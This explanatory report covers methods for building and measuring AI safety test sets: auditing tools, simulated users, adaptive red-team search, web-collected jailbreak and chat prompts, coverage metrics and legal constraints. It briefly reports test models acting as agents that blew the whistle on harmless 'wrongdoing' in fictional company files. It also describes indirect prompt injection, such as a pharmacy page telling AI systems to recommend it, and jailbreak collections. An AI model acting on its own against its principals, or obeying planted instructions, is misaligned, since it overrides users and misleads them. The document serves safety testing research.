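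A model called the auditor carries out each instruction. It plays the user and invents the tools and their results, as Bloom's rollout model does, but it can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach, or write the beginning of the target model's reply. A grader then scores each conversation on 36 scales, and researchers read the conversations that look worrying. Early auditors asked leading questions, stopped after one refusal, or badgered the target model into behaviour that only matters if it happens unprompted. Anthropic reduced these problems by rewriting the auditor's instructions, but says it has not fully solved them.

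In early tests with Petri, some target models acting as agents in fictional companies tried to blow the whistle on wrongdoing they found in the company's files. They sometimes did this even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. Few people would think to write a test question about such cases. The researchers then ran controlled experiments to find out what influenced the behaviour.

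Petri averages a model's score for each behaviour over all the scenarios, most of which have nothing to do with that behaviour, so the average is not a failure rate. Suppose 11 of the 111 scenarios give a model a reason to deceive the user, and it gets the top score of 1 for deception in those and 0 in the rest. Its average is about 0.10. If the testers add another 111 scenarios on unrelated subjects, the average falls to 0.05, although the model hasn't changed. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models. Bloom's rates are easier to interpret because all its scenarios concern one behaviour, though the rates still depend on which scenarios it generates.

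Anthropic suggests using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure it. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Petri 3.0 Adds Realism, Adaptability to AI Model Evaluations* reports that the latest version of Petri connects directly to Bloom. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Later versions of Petri are designed to make the scenarios more realistic.

### Simulated users are easier to deal with

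Both tools rely on a language model to play a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer service tasks, using the same agent. The simulators were more cooperative than the people and more like one another. They tended to provide all the details at the start, and when the agent made a mistake they quietly tried something else instead of complaining. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with simulators. On an index of realism from 0 to 100, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at playing users.

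*Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that conversations with real and simulated users also fail for different reasons. With real people, the user was the main source of 62.2% of the failures. Simulated users exposed more of the agent's own errors and fewer of the difficulties that real people create.

Neither study measured safety, but the same problem probably affects safety tests. A simulated patient who gives the drug, the dose and the diagnosis in the first message is easier to advise than a real one who mentions in the fifth message that the tablets are for epilepsy. Testing with the simulated patient would therefore make a chatbot look safer than it is. But a simulator told to produce a failure may push much harder than most patients do, so the tests could overstate or understate safety overall.

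### Searching for prompts that work

Bloom generates its scenarios first and then runs them all, whereas an adaptive search uses the results of earlier prompts to choose the next ones. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) is an influential early example of adaptive search, tested on Llama 2 and other models of that period.

For the medicine test, the method would start with a grid of 12 medicines and 10 reasons for stopping, with one prompt in each of the 120 cells. In each round, the software picks a prompt from the grid, perhaps one about stopping a statin because of the cost, and a different cell to improve, perhaps insulin and "I feel better now". It favours cells whose current prompts are poor at drawing bad answers from the target model. A language model rewrites the statin prompt to fit the insulin cell, and the software discards the new prompt if it is too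 similar to the old one. Otherwise, the target model answers the new prompt. A grader compares this answer with the one that the insulin cell's current prompt produced, and the software keeps whichever prompt produced the worse answer.

The search works because a wording that causes a failure in one cell often causes one in another. Samvelyan and colleagues also tried it on trivia, with a grid of topics, question words and question lengths. They searched for questions that a small Llama 2 model would get wrong, using the answers of a larger Llama 2 model as the reference. The search filled 97% of the grid, compared with 90% for a version that wrote every question from scratch, and its questions were more varied.

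Requiring variety lowers the share of prompts that succeed. In the safety experiments, 92% of the prompts in the final grid produced a failure. Without the rule against similar prompts, 99% did, but the prompts were much more alike, so a team that looked only at the success rate would choose the worse test set. *RainbowPlus* (2025), which describes a later version of the method, criticises the original for keeping only one prompt per cell, because the grid then doesn't show whether a cell has one way to fail or fifty.

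### What a search's success rate means

Suppose a search tries 10,000 prompts about medicines and keeps the 50 that produce a failure. The team can truthfully report that the model fails on 100% of the test set, although it failed on only 0.5% of the prompts tried. The 0.5% isn't the failure rate in real use either, because many of the prompts were variations of ones that had already caused failures, and real users don't choose their messages that way.

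The 100% may also fall when the prompts are rerun. If 50 of the 10,000 prompts elicit a failure every time and the others never do, rerunning those 50 will produce 50 failures. But if every prompt has a 0.5% chance of eliciting a failure, the search will also find about 50 failures, and rerunning those prompts will most likely produce none. Testers therefore need to rerun the prompts they keep before reporting how often those prompts elicit failures.

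A search keeps whatever the grader marks as a failure, so it also collects the grader's mistakes. When Samvelyan and colleagues applied their method to cybersecurity, the automated grader counted every prompt in the final grids as a successful attack. Human experts agreed on 80% to 94% of them, depending on the target model.

The prompts are also partly specific to the model used to find them. On other models they worked about half as often on average, but the success rate varied widely. Prompts found using Vicuna worked 93% of the time on Mistral, while prompts found using Mistral worked 1% of the time on Llama 2.

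This matters when developers use the results to fix a model. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2 to refuse 1,200 of the prompts they had found, and its failure rate on 300 others from the same method fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran a new search against the retrained model, 39% of the prompts in the resulting grid caused failures, so rerunning only the old prompts would have made the problem look almost gone.

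Success rates also depend on what testers count. In some of their experiments, Samvelyan and colleagues counted a prompt as successful if any of four responses was harmful. A prompt that produces a harmful response 20% of the time would meet that standard 59% of the time. The gap was larger on Crucible, a website where people try to defeat the protections on language models. Users succeeded in 1.97% of their 214,271 attempts, but eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they tried (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*). *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published conclusions about which system is safer rest on comparing success rates that don't measure the same thing.

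Real conversations can have the same selection problem. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) reports a substantive model error in 72.2% of 1,875 conversations with real users. But the conversations came from a pool already filtered to keep those likely to contain problems, so the figure doesn't mean that the model fails in most conversations.

### Human and automated testers

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a model trained to find weaknesses in other models and compares it with human testers. GPT-Red and the human testers worked separately on the same scenarios, trying to make GPT-5.1 follow instructions planted in material it read during a task. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the people in 13%, so in at least 71% of the scenarios GPT-Red found weaknesses that the people missed. OpenAI gives only these totals, which don't show whether the people succeeded in any scenario where GPT-Red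 failed.

Anthropic's automated tester, Anvil, produced similar results in November 2026, according to *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. In biosecurity tests, Anvil found more serious weaknesses than human testers in 23 of 24 combinations and tied in the other. In another test, it found a substantial leak of information about a model's reasoning in 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200.

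The best evidence of what automated testers miss comes from a test of a computer network, not a language model. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested an AI system called ARTEMIS against a group of security professionals on the same live network. Gray Swan's *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* reports that ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of 90% of the people. But it missed some flaws that people found. When the researchers gave it hints about four of these, it found each one at least once, so it had the skill to exploit them but hadn't recognised the signs of them. It also tended to move on from a machine after finding something minor there.

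Crucible's data suggest that automation helped most on challenges that called for systematic trial and error, while people working by hand were sometimes faster on those that needed a creative idea. Users solved 69.5% of the challenges on which they used some automation and 47.6% of those they attempted by hand. However, users chose their own methods, and those who could write a script may have been more skilled to begin with. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that open competitions attract many beginners, so the average participant is a poor guide to what an expert can do.

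Some of the difference may come from the testers' instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that instructions for people tend to be long and specific to a subject, while those for agents tend to target harm in general. An agent told only to act as an expert has less to go on than a pharmacist with a detailed brief. People may also notice things that are hard to put in a brief, as when OpenAI's expert testers felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off. *Bridging the Scale Gap* (2026) tries to combine human and automated testing for image generators. People write prompts that look harmless but produce pictures that are offensive in a particular cultural context, and software expands these prompts into a larger set.

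Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes a testing agent that let a single operator run 674 attempts on a Llama model in about three hours. Such agents sometimes refuse to write tests on sensitive subjects such as self-harm, because the model behind them misclassifies the test as a real attempt to cause harm.

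## Collecting prompts and pages from the web

A generator works from a seed, so its prompts tend to stay close to what the team already had in mind. People online write things that a team might not think of. Someone posting on a patient forum might mention their tablets in passing, misspell the name and leave out the diagnosis. Testers therefore also collect existing text, including prompts that users have shared, logs of conversations with chatbots, and web pages that a model might read during a task. They often use a crawler, a program that downloads pages and follows their links. Scraping is the extraction of the text they need from those pages.

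### The steps of a collection

Suppose the team behind the medicine test wants real messages from people who are thinking of stopping a drug. It first chooses sources, perhaps two patient forums and a public set of chatbot conversations. Later steps can't correct a poor choice of sources. For example, a forum about antidepressant withdrawal attracts people who are struggling to stop, while people who stopped without trouble have little reason to join.

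A crawler then downloads the pages, but it misses those that require a login or that nothing links to. Some sites also block particular crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that 16.9% of the reputable news sites it studied refused requests from two crawlers identified as Anthropic's. A script that doesn't check for refusals may save the refusal notice as if it were an article.

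Next, software extracts the text by stripping out menus, adverts and code. On a forum, it also has to separate each message from the replies. Otherwise, a post about quitting tablets may end with another member's advice to ring the doctor, and the prompt will contain the right answer. Extraction can also discard the text that testers want. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports a search of web pages for instructions to AI systems. About 70% of those found were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display.

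The team then removes duplicates. If 300 of 1,000 messages are copies of one popular post, the failure rate depends heavily on how the model handles that post. A count of the copies is still useful because a message that 300 people chose to repeat may be one that many users will send.

Removing personal data is harder. A script can find phone numbers and email addresses, but it will miss identifying phrases such as "the only vet in our village". It may also delete disease names such as Parkinson's and Crohn's because they contain surnames.

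The team then labels the messages, for example to separate people who want to stop a medicine from people who forgot a dose. It can use the forum's own tags, a keyword search or a language model, but any of these can miss a person who writes "I'm done with the little white ones". Somebody should therefore read a sample of the accepted messages to find false alarms and a sample of the rejected ones to find omissions.

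Finally, the team records when people wrote the messages and when the crawler collected them, because medical advice changes and a model may have seen an older message during training. Reposts also cause trouble here, since a copy often shows the date it was reposted instead of the date the original was written.

### Prompts shared on forums

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes JailbreakHub, an early large collection of prompts that people shared online. It covers December 2022 to December 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT. The researchers were mainly interested in prompts written to bypass a model's safeguards, but they also collected ordinary ones for comparison.

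The researchers collected prompts from 14 sources: three Reddit communities, six servers on the chat service Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. On Reddit, they used members' post tags to find posts containing prompts. A script extracted the prompts, and two researchers reviewed them. On Discord, the team looked through the 20 largest ChatGPT servers it had found and collected every post from the channels where members shared prompts.

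The researchers collected 15,140 prompts and labelled 1,405 of them as attempts to bypass safeguards. They based most of the labels on the users' own tags or on where the prompt appeared. For instance, they counted every prompt from a website devoted to bypassing safeguards as such an attempt.

| Platform | Prompts collected | Labelled as bypass attempts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit | 1,055 | 425 | 40% |
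| Discord | 1,106 | 469 | 42% |
| Prompt-sharing websites | 12,763 | 509 | 4% |
| Existing datasets | 216 | 2 | 1% |
| Total | 15,140 | 1,405 | 9% |

The 9% doesn't measure how common such attempts were, even among shared prompts. All 176 prompts collected from the largest Reddit community have the label, apparently because the researchers took only posts that members had tagged that way. One website, FlowGPT, supplied 8,754 prompts, and without them the share would be about 16%.

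To check the labels, three people independently judged 200 prompts of each kind. Their agreement with one another was 0.925, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. This suggests that the distinction is clear enough for people to apply, but it doesn't measure how often they agreed with the users' tags.

People who share prompts usually choose ones that worked or that they found funny, and rarely post the many attempts that ended in a refusal. One of the websites also let users vote on how well each prompt worked. The collection therefore can't show how often such attempts succeed.

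The sources also changed during the year. One website stopped updating after May 2023, and from September onwards websites supplied more than 75% of the labelled prompts. A team that had watched only Reddit and Discord might have concluded that interest was fading, when people had moved to websites. JailbreakHub is now a historical record because its prompts were written for models that few people still use.

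### Conversations shared by consent

Private conversations with chatbots are a better guide to ordinary use than forum posts, but a crawler can't reach them. *WildChat* (2024) collected them by offering free chatbots, which ran OpenAI's models, on Hugging Face, a website where people share machine learning models. Visitors needed no account, but they had to agree twice to the collection and release of their conversations. The first release contained about a million conversations, gathered between April 2023 and May 2024. According to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), the largest public release runs to July 2025 and leaves out conversations flagged as toxic.

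The users who consented may not be typical, since visitors to Hugging Face probably know more about technology than most people. *Trust No Bot* (2024) warns that the arrangement may also have encouraged sensitive or forbidden requests. People can use an anonymous chatbot to ask for things they wouldn't want linked to their own accounts.

A few people also account for much of the data. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) found that 34% of the 573,453 English conversations in the first release asked for fiction. When they counted only one conversation per user, the share fell to 7.1%. One person asked for versions of the same time-travel story in more than 30 conversations. Suppose a model fails on 10% of fiction requests and on nothing else. Its failure rate would be 3.4% if testers counted every conversation and 0.7% if they counted each user once. Both rates are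 valid, but the first describes the model's workload and the second is closer to a typical user's experience.

Software removed names and email addresses from WildChat, but later researchers still found sensitive details. They told the dataset's creators, who removed more. Users had agreed to publication, though some may not have read the notice carefully, and the people they wrote about had not agreed.

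Researchers who reuse the conversations often clean them further. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), for example, excluded conversations tagged as adversarial or explicit before sampling 100,000. That makes sense for a study of everyday failures, but a safety team may want the conversations that such a filter removes. In the first release, 17% of the English conversations are labeled toxic. About 71% of those involve fiction, but dropping them all would also remove some 27,000 that don't.

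Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, show how much work it takes to find prompts on one subject in such a collection. They searched 3.2 million WildChat conversations for questions about digital security and privacy. About half were in English. After excluding toxic conversations, duplicates and empty messages, they had 2.3 million prompts. They then removed very long prompts and those that opened with familiar phrases for bypassing safeguards, which left 1.7 million. Two language models judged whether each remaining prompt was on topic, and a third broke ties. The researchers selected 14,727 prompts, less than 1% of the 1.7 million.

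The researchers tested this classifier on 500 prompts they had labelled by hand. Of the prompts it selected, 98% were on topic (its precision), and it found 86% of the on-topic prompts (its recall). Both figures need some caution, because on-topic prompts are so rare that the researchers had searched for security keywords to find enough for the test. The recall figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the classifier finds on-topic prompts that use none of those keywords.

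The precision may also be lower in the full collection, where on-topic prompts are much scarcer than in the test. The test's 98% precision corresponds to about one false alarm among 426 unrelated prompts. At that rate, 1.7 million prompts would produce about 4,000 false alarms, more than a quarter of the 14,727. The true number is probably much smaller, because the test's unrelated prompts contained security words and were unusually easy to confuse with on-topic ones.

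Kim and colleagues also read 500 rejected prompts on which the first two models had disagreed. They found 48 that belonged in the collection, all similar to prompts already there. This suggests that wrongly rejecting such prompts did not narrow the range of subjects much, though prompts that both models wrongly rejected could still differ from those in the collection.

Researchers have also used WildChat to predict a new model's failure rates, but Kim and colleagues used it to compare the quality of models' answers. They picked 270 requests for advice, 30 from each of nine categories, and ran each request ten times on five models. GPT 5.5's average answer was good on 98% of the prompts, and Llama 4's was good on 47%. Every category had equal weight, so these aren't the rates WildChat's users would have seen.

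Some mistakes came from the way people write. Llama 4 read "dox", which means to publish someone's private details, as the antibiotic doxycycline. A language model writing test questions about online harassment might well have included enough context to prevent this mistake.

### Instructions hidden in web pages

Web pages matter to testers because agents read them. For example, a user might ask an agent to compare pharmacies' prices, and one pharmacy's page might contain a line telling AI systems to recommend that pharmacy. This is an indirect prompt injection, an instruction planted in material that a model reads during a task. Testers can invent examples, but they also need to know which instructions people actually plant.

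In *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026), Google reports that it searched for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion pages each month. A program first looked for phrases that often appear in these instructions. Most matches were harmless, and many came from research papers, blog posts and security articles about the subject. Google then used its Gemini model to assess the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it fit the surrounding text. Finally, people reviewed the results.

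Many of the confirmed cases were pranks. Other site owners wanted to add useful context to AI summaries, promote their business, or keep AI systems away. A few tried to steal data or damage the user's computer, though most of these attempts looked like experiments and used simple methods. Google repeated the search on several snapshots and found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

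Google doesn't give the counts behind that percentage, so it could mean a rise from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also doesn't say whether it counted pages or websites. The difference can be large, because one owner can add the same line to every page of a large site. Khodayari and colleagues, who searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot and two other sources, found one wording on 1,463 pages from only two hosts (roughly, websites) and another on 1,019 pages from 1,018 hosts.

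The rise may well be real, since planting instructions becomes more worthwhile as more people use agents. But two snapshots three months apart are weak evidence of a trend, especially because the pages in the archive change from month to month.

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl for 3,963 phrases and got 27,860 matches. After review, they confirmed 12,075 cases on 9,676 pages. Their other two sources, which index machines connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387 confirmed cases out of 31,206 matches. 54 templates accounted for 95% of the confirmed cases, so a test that used every case would mostly repeat the same templates.

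Two reviewers checked the matches, grouping those with the same wording and surroundings to save time. They accepted every match in a page's headers, the technical information that a server sends before the page, without judging each one individually. This rule is reasonable because such phrases have no normal purpose there, but header matches made up about 45% of the confirmed Common Crawl cases.

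About 8 in every million pages the researchers searched were affected. A random sample of 100,000 pages would probably contain one or none, so testers have to search for specific phrases. These searches find only wordings similar to those already on the testers' list, and Google acknowledges that its own search may miss unusual ones.

### Building scenarios from collected facts

Testers can also collect facts and have a generator write the prompts. Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026) did this in *DailySafe* for everyday tasks made dangerous by something the user mentioned or showed earlier. For example, a user cuts raw chicken on a board and later asks for help preparing tomatoes on the same board, which now looks empty.

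The researchers began with topics from WildChat and from a public set of conversations from Anthropic. For each topic, they looked up documented hazards in public health guidelines, consumer advice and product safety reports. They reduced each scenario to the user's goal, the risk, and the conditions under which it arises. A language model turned this outline into three or four user messages, and the researchers added photographs. Human reviewers rejected or revised scenarios with unsupported hazards or implausible conversations. The finished set has 195 scenarios, including one in which a woman plans to sleep in a mask with magnetic clips beside a partner who has a pacemaker.

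The same method would suit the medicine test. The user's goal could be to cut monthly spending, the condition that they take a beta blocker every day, and the risk that stopping it suddenly can cause serious heart problems. A generator could have the user list the prescription among their bills in the first message and, in the third, ask the chatbot to cancel everything that isn't urgent. A team that asked only for "messages about quitting medicine" would be unlikely to get this conversation.

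Deng and colleagues tested 16 models. The safest, Claude Opus 5.5, handled 92.7% of scenarios safely, followed by GPT-6 Sol at 92.5%, while a small Qwen model scored lowest at 2.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 was also the grader, and it agreed with people's judgements of safety on 269 of 300 conversations, which is reliable enough to distinguish the highest score from the lowest but not to rank the top two models.

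The researchers also changed one earlier fact in 60 of the scenarios to test whether the models' advice depended on it. For example, a van was too tall for a garage in one version and fitted in the other. GPT-6 Sol supported the user's plan in 17% of runs when the danger was present and 85% when it wasn't. So the model was responding to the change, though it still held back in some runs without the danger.

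Basing scenarios on collected facts makes each one believable but doesn't make the mix representative. DailySafe has 36 scenarios about food and 11 about finance, but these counts don't measure how often people encounter either kind of danger. The user's messages are also fixed in advance, so if a model warns about the chicken immediately, the user's next message ignores the warning.

### What crawlers can't see

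Google's scan left out most social media, because Common Crawl skips pages behind logins and sites that forbid crawling. This gap could matter a great deal for the medicine test, since people may discuss quitting a drug only in a private patients' group.

The archive is incomplete even for ordinary websites. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) compared lists of sites built mainly from Common Crawl with the official registers of five countries. The share of registered addresses on the lists ranged from 13% in Germany to 31% in Poland. Some registered addresses have no working website, but that explains only part of the gap. In a random sample of 10,000 Slovak addresses, 7,787 responded and only 2,254 were on the list.

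Sites that refuse crawlers also differ from those that admit them. A site can list the crawlers it wants to keep out in a file called robots.txt. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that, among news sites with such a file, 60.0% of reputable ones disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. In September 2023, the figure for reputable sites was 23%. A team that collects articles about statins and respects these files could therefore end up with a larger share of scare stories than it would have a few years ago, even if the articles hadn't changed.

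What a crawler can collect also depends on who runs it, so two teams that follow the same written procedure may get different pages. According to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), *The Times*, *Le Monde* and several other newspapers allow OpenAI's crawlers but block other popular AI crawlers because of licensing agreements.

Collections also go out of date. Kim and colleagues kept WildChat's prompts but discarded its answers, which came from outdated models. Prompts also become outdated, though more slowly. Chatbots in 2023 often misunderstood their users, and few people would have asked one to manage a prescription.

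### When tests become training data

Developers train models on large amounts of web text, so a test set published online can end up in a later model's training data. A developer may include it deliberately, or a crawler may pick up a copy from a forum where people are discussing the questions. WildChat trained a model on conversations from the first few months of its collection but held back 14,743 conversations for a benchmark.

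Training on a test usually makes a model look safer than it is. Samvelyan and colleagues found that Llama 2 could learn to refuse almost all the prompts from one search and still fail on many from the next. DailySafe could have this problem in future because its scenarios are public. Its source conversations were already public, but the generator rewrote them, which should make it harder for a model to benefit from having seen the originals.

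Keeping the prompts private reduces the risk, but it also prevents outsiders from finding errors in them, as they did with the reversed answer key in Anthropic's 2022 questions. Testing a company's model also usually means sending the prompts to the company's servers, so testers need an agreement that the company won't store the prompts or train on them. Some test makers publish their prompts with a unique string of characters so that developers can find and exclude the files, but this works only if developers look for the string and nobody copies the prompts without it.

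Another approach is to collect only text written after the target model's training data ends and compare the model's results on it with those on older material. If a model fails on 1% of the older prompts and 4% of the newer ones, it may have seen the older ones in training. The newer prompts might also be harder, as the January 2025 prompts about presidential pardons seem to have been for o3-mini. Once developers train the next model on more recent text, the set no longer postdates the training data, so testers have to keep collecting.

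### Rules about collecting text

The IETF's *RFC 9309*, the technical standard for robots.txt files, says that crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules in these files and that the rules are not a form of access authorisation. A site's terms of use may impose separate restrictions. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that such terms restricted 45% of C4, a large collection of web text, and often contradicted the same sites' robots.txt files. A team that checks only the robots.txt file or only the terms can easily violate the other.

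European Union copyright law allows automated analysis of lawfully accessible text unless the rights holder has opted out in a machine-readable form. Research organisations have a separate exception for scientific research, which applies even if the rights holder has opted out. A company testing its own product would normally have to rely on the general rule.

An opt-out may not reflect a decision by the site's owner. Lawenda found that the default settings of website platforms and hosting companies produced between 15% and 78% of opt-outs, depending on the country. A collector still has to respect these opt-outs, but they aren't a reliable measure of what owners want.

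Site owners may also withdraw permission after a crawl. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined a dataset built from Common Crawl, which obeys robots.txt, and found 353,000 robots.txt files that mentioned Common Crawl's crawler. The researchers suspect that many owners added the rule after the archive had copied their pages. A team that works from a stored copy should therefore check both the current file and the one from the day of the crawl.

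Data protection law applies to personal information even when anyone can read it. The draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), from the board of European data protection authorities (EDPB), cover scraping to train models, not to test them. Comments closed on 30 October 2026, so the final text may differ, but the draft is still a useful indication of how regulators might view a test set. Slaughter and May, a law firm, says the draft treats a developer's legitimate interests as the most likely legal basis for scraping and effectively rules out consent. The WildChat team could ask users for permission because it ran the chatbot, but someone crawling a forum has no practical way to ask everyone who has posted there.

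According to Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean for AI Training Datasets?* (2026), the draft also covers organisations that reuse data scraped by others, so downloading an existing collection doesn't avoid these duties. Reed Smith, another law firm, lists safeguards that would strengthen a developer's case, including filtering, replacing names with codes, publishing a list of scraped sites and letting people opt out. It adds that collecting sensitive data by accident isn't automatically unlawful if the developer has proper safeguards. The medicine test would be harder to defend because it would collect health information on purpose.

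The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to give qualifying researchers access to publicly available data for studying systemic risks in the EU. A university could use this access to study how people on a social network discuss AI medical advice. The access wouldn't cover private groups, and the Act doesn't give companies a general right to gather prompts for their own tests.

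### Rules about testing other companies' models

Outside testers also need permission to run the prompts they have collected. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, have barred people from extracting output automatically and from bypassing protective measures. Companies sell automated access through programming interfaces, but the model behind such an interface may lack the public chatbot's filters and instructions. Testing the chatbot itself with a script can break the rules, and testers whose prompts look like misuse may lose their accounts partway through a test.

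In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and responsibly report what they find, and also protect them from account suspension. The second protection is harder to design, because someone trying to cause harm could claim to be a researcher. They suggested that companies could let universities or other trusted organisations vet applicants, or offer an independent review of suspensions.

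Reward programmes already allow outsiders to do some testing. Google says its programme for reporting AI vulnerabilities is open to external researchers. But such programmes pay for specific weaknesses covered by their rules. A researcher who wants to send 10,000 ordinary questions about medicines to measure a failure rate may have no such weakness to report.

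## Measuring what a large test set covers

The medicine test's 4,800 template prompts cover all 12 medicines on the team's list. If a pharmacy stocks 2,000 medicines, the same prompts cover 0.6% of them. Both figures are correct. Coverage is the share of relevant situations that a test set touches, so it has no meaning until someone says which situations they are counting. With a list, the calculation is simple:

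coverage = items on the list with at least one prompt ÷ all items on the list

### Counting categories and policy clauses

A team can write its own list, as the medicine team did, or take it from written rules. In *Inverting the Shield*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe POLARIS, a tool that derives test prompts from safety policies. They used 16 policies from nine AI companies and the prohibitions in four Chinese regulatory documents.

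A language model splits each policy into single prohibitions and translates them into formal logic. "Do not compromise the privacy of others" becomes a statement that if x is a user and p is another person's privacy, x must not compromise p. Software then joins the people, objects and actions from all the prohibitions into one network. It merges near-synonyms such as "client" and "user", and a language model adds links the policies don't state, such as one from privacy to medical records. A random walk through the network picks out a chain of linked items, which a generator turns into a prompt. Testers can trace each prompt back to the clause it came from. One batch of 28,660 prompts cost about $70 and took less than five hours.

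POLARIS covered every clause in all 13 policy sources for which Lu and colleagues report results. Since the tool starts from the clauses, this mostly confirms that it didn't drop any. Several older test sets also had high coverage. AdvBench, which has only 520 prompts, covered at least 83% of the clauses in every source. AirBench covered every clause in nine of the sources and at least 87.5% in the others. MaliciousInstruct had the lowest coverage, ranging from 37.5% to 91% across the sources.

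These scores are high partly because one prompt is enough to cover a clause. A clause against harmful medical advice would count as covered after a single question about statins, and the other 4,799 medicine prompts would add nothing to its coverage. When a policy is short, each rule also has a large effect on the percentage. The scores for Mistral's terms are all multiples of 12.5%, which suggests that the terms contain eight rules and that missing one lowers the score by 12.5 points.

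A prompt written for a clause may also fail to match it. In Lu and colleagues' check, 92.9% of the prompts matched the prohibition they came from, compared with 88.9% when a language model wrote prompts directly from the policy text, without the logic or the network. The logic and the network help, but a team without them could get a match rate almost as high by giving a model the policy text.

### Measuring the distance between prompts

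Testers can partly distinguish 40 versions of one question from 40 different questions by using embeddings, the lists of numbers they also use to find near-copies. Counting clauses doesn't show this difference. If we treat each list as an arrow, the cosine distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their arrows. This distance is 0 when the arrows point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

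Lu and colleagues used this distance to compare POLARIS with ten existing test sets. They counted an existing prompt as covered if at least one POLARIS prompt lay within a chosen threshold, τ, of it. They counted a POLARIS prompt as novel if no existing prompt lay within τ of it.

coverage = total weight of the existing prompts that have a POLARIS prompt within τ

novelty = 1 − total weight of the POLARIS prompts that have an existing prompt within τ

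The weights stop many near-copies from dominating the score. Each prompt's weight is s ÷ (the sum of s over its whole set), where s is the distance to its 15th-nearest neighbour in that set, so isolated prompts count for more. The following example is small, so it uses the nearest neighbour instead of the 15th. Suppose an existing set has eight similar questions about statins, each with s = 0.1, and two unusual questions, each with s = 0.6, for a total of 2.0. A new set that matches only the statin questions covers 80% of the prompts but 0.8 ÷ 2.0 = 40% of the weight.

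The choice of threshold changes the results a great deal:

| Existing test set | Score for POLARIS | τ = 0.4 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench | Coverage | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| | Novelty | 83% | 50% | 16% |
| HarmBench | Coverage | 45% | 74% | 93% |
| | Novelty | 96% | 78% | 35% |
| AirBench | Coverage | 29% | 68% | 95% |
| | Novelty | 81% | 35% | 6% |
| SOS-Bench | Coverage | 9% | 54% | 95% |
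| | Novelty | 99% | 92% | 63% |

At the loosest threshold, 0.6, POLARIS covers more than 90% of eight of the ten existing sets, but at 0.4 it reaches that level for only two. Loosening the threshold can only raise coverage and lower novelty, so quoting 93% coverage of HarmBench at 0.6 alongside 96% novelty at 0.4 would flatter the tool. Lu and colleagues highlight both scores at 0.6, which is fairer, and also publish those at the other thresholds.

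A team can't determine the right threshold mathematically, but it could show a pharmacist 200 pairs of prompts at various distances and ask, for each pair, whether a model that handles one prompt safely would probably handle the other safely too.

The scores also depend on set size. Adding prompts never lowers a set's coverage, so a tool that generates tens of thousands has an advantage. AirBench is also large, with several thousand prompts, and only 6% of the POLARIS set counts as novel compared with it at 0.6. By this measure, a team that already runs AirBench would gain few new subjects from the POLARIS set.

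The scores also depend on the generator. When Lu and colleagues replaced a small Llama 3 model with the larger GPT-OSS-20B, using the same policies and method, coverage of HarmBench at 0.6 fell from 93% to 80% and novelty rose from 35% to 53%. They consider the larger model more creative. It may also have drifted away from subjects that HarmBench's designers had good reasons to include, and we can't tell creativity from drift using these scores.

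Developers can also raise coverage by aiming the generated prompts at the set they will use for comparison. SOS-Bench tests dangerous scientific knowledge, which the policies hardly emphasised. After Lu and colleagues steered the generator towards SOS-Bench's six scientific fields, coverage at 0.5 rose from 54% to 69%. This improves the test for a team worried about those fields, but doesn't broaden it in any other direction.

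### Looking inside the target model

An embedding usually comes from a separate model, and the target model may process two prompts with similar embeddings quite differently. Another approach is to measure what the prompts activate inside the target model. Engineers test small neural networks this way, by measuring the share of neurons, the network's basic computing units, that a test set activates. This works poorly for language models because almost any unfamiliar text, even a cake recipe added to a safety test, activates neurons that the earlier prompts did not and so increases the measured coverage.

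*RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets three requirements for a better measure of coverage. The measure should rise clearly when testers add prompts that expose failures, but hardly at all when they add rephrasings of existing prompts or harmless prompts.

To build such a measure, they ran 100 harmful prompts, balanced across categories, through the target model. They recorded the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that its layers compute while processing a prompt. A standard technique called principal component analysis then found the 64 directions along which these hidden states varied most. Wei and colleagues treat the directions as features related to safety. A new prompt's score on feature j is

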